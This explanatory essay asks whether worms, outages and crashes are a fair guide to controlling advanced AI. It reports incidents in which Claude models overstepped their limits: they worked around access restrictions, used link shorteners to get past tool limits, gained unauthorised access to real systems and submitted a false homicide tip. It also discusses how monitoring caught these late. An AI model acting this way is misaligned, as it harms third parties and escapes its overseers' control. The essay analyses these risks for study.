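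The outages are more relevant to another danger that Bengio and colleagues describe. AI systems won't need to seize influence if people hand it to them, and an organisation that keeps paying staff to check AI decisions may lose out to one that doesn't. AWS had handed its DNS records to automation. When the automation failed, engineers could repair the records by hand only because they still understood the work. Staff at an organisation that has relied on AI for years may not have that understanding.

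### What happens when copies compete?

The philosopher Maarten Boudry argues in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that whether AI stays under control depends less on its intelligence than on who decides which copies survive. He points out that developers have selected chess programs for strength for decades, and that the programs now far outplay grandmasters but are no harder to control. He argues that a drive to survive or dominate must either be in the program from the start or develop over thousands of generations of blind selection, in which copies reproduce unsupervised and the hardest to destroy leave the most descendants. He likens today's AI to a domestic animal, because companies favour obedient, helpful models and retrain those that misbehave.

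Boudry thinks some AI will probably "go feral" one day, through accident or malice, and that people would struggle to eradicate it. But he doesn't expect this to end the world. He considers computer viruses the closest comparison, and defenders have been in an arms race with virus writers for decades without a true catastrophe. He adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction.

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, whom Boudry quotes, find the comparison with domestic animals falsely reassuring. Farmers select for traits like milk and fur, which have little effect on how controllable an animal is, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability, the very advantage that lets people control animals. They also argue that imperfect containment is self-defeating because it leaves behind whatever is best at evading it, much as antibiotics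 produce resistant bacteria.

Something like this happened to WannaCry. After Hutchins stopped the original worm, versions without a working kill switch almost entirely replaced it. People made those changes, but nobody decided which version would become the most common. The successful versions couldn't encrypt anything. This fits Boudry's point about parasites, since owners have little reason to remove a worm that does no visible damage.

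Boudry mentions an exception to his own rule about extinction. Early humans wiped out several species of large animals, apparently because they were so much more intelligent than their prey. He replies that feral AI would have to compete with tame AI on people's side. This is a fair reply if the tame AI is about as capable and people use it, but people often don't use defences they already have, as with the NHS's unpatched computers.

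### Are worms and crashes the right comparison?

All these writers use computing's past, at least in part, as a *reference class*, a set of past cases used to estimate the chance of a future outcome. Computing's past is a good reference class only if its cases resemble advanced AI in the ways that matter for control.

| Feature | Past worms, crashes and outages | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Acts faster than people can | Yes | Yes, in many tasks |
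| Copies itself or is easy to copy | Yes, and Slammer needed only 404 bytes | Yes, but a capable model needs far more computing power |
| Runs in many places at once | Yes | Yes |
| Interacts with other systems in unforeseen ways | Yes, as in the flash crash | Yes, as when Anthropic's agents sabotaged one another |
| Plans ahead | Only the people behind it did | Increasingly |
| Learns from defenders | Only through new code from people | Yes, to some extent |
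| Finds new means to a goal | Rarely | Yes |

The missing abilities make past recoveries less reassuring, because many of the defences worked only against software that couldn't respond to them. Purdue's programmers stopped the Morris worm by creating a folder with the name it needed, and a program that could choose another name would have got past them. Thirty recoveries were already weak evidence about how the next 30 incidents would go, and they are weaker evidence still if the software involved can adapt.

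But the same differences make past failures less alarming, because much of the damage came from programs, such as the Morris worm and Knight's, that couldn't detect even the obvious harm they were doing. A system that understands its owner's wishes might stop and ask. Companies can also switch off the models they run on their own computers, which a worm's author can't do with copies already released.

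The people behind the worms could plan and learn. They redesigned Conficker and bypassed WannaCry's kill switch, and defenders did only moderately well against them. If an AI worm could make such changes by itself in minutes, these cases would be a better guide to it than Slammer, but they would still overstate how well defenders would do.

No single reference class suits every danger from AI. If a company's own model misbehaves on its own servers, the nearest cases are the outages, in which owners had full authority over their systems but took time to find the fault. A criminal who releases a free model to break into strangers' computers is more like someone who writes a worm. Trading agents from many companies could cause another flash crash. For an AI system that deliberately deceives the people monitoring it, the nearest match is Stuxnet, which showed the operators at Natanz false readings.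 But people planned that deception in detail, so Stuxnet is weak evidence of how likely an AI system is to start deceiving anyone.

### How long did Anthropic take to notice?

Incidents with current AI systems are more direct evidence. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of unintended action by its Claude models:

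- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting sensitive forms on real websites
- working around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get past limits on Claude's own tool for fetching web pages

Federal, state and local agencies in the United States ran some of the websites. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal effects.

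On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks and perform them on randomly selected web pages. One page concerned an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and included a police tip form. The model submitted a tip in which it claimed to remember someone "matching the description", although the website gave no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms. Mueller could fairly say that people had decided what the machine would do, but their decision was to let it choose its own tasks.

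The tip did no known harm. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police later found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and that nobody had forwarded it to them. They knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them, on 7 October according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic told them 81 days after the tip, which is closer to three months.

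Anthropic had no difficulty stopping its models once it knew what they were doing. It turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour. As at Knight Capital, the weak point was detecting the problem. Unlike a worm's creator, Anthropic kept transcripts of what its models had done and could search them afterwards.

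Even so, some more serious incidents took a long time to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security exercises. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some transcripts, and the company discovered the fourth case, from January, only after more turned up in August.

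It then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. Some automatic check was unavoidable, because a person reading one flagged transcript a minute without a break would have needed more than 17 years. The search found the four known cases again, which is a useful test of the method, and no others as serious. But a model reviewing the work of similar models may share their blind spots, much as AT&T's switches all shared one bug.

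Anthropic found that the models kept to the exercises they were given, did not try to hide what they did, and in some cases tried to stop. This is far from the deliberate escape that Bengio and colleagues fear. But when researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions while acknowledging that it might do real harm.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had similar trouble with Mythos 5. In 9 of its 43 test runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model was running without its usual cybersecurity safeguards, so the 9-in-43 rate does not show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

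These cases give Narayanan and Kapoor some support, since the company could halt its models and stricter limits on their access would have prevented most of the trouble. But monitoring, one of the methods they rely on, was weeks or months late. The models also behaved differently from older software when something blocked them. Anthropic calls most of the behaviour in its October report "persistence", meaning that when Claude couldn't complete a task as given, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

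The 81-day delay did little harm in Philadelphia because the model had submitted one tip and had not copied itself. The household AI worm that Zhou and Freeman consider possible could spread very widely in that time.
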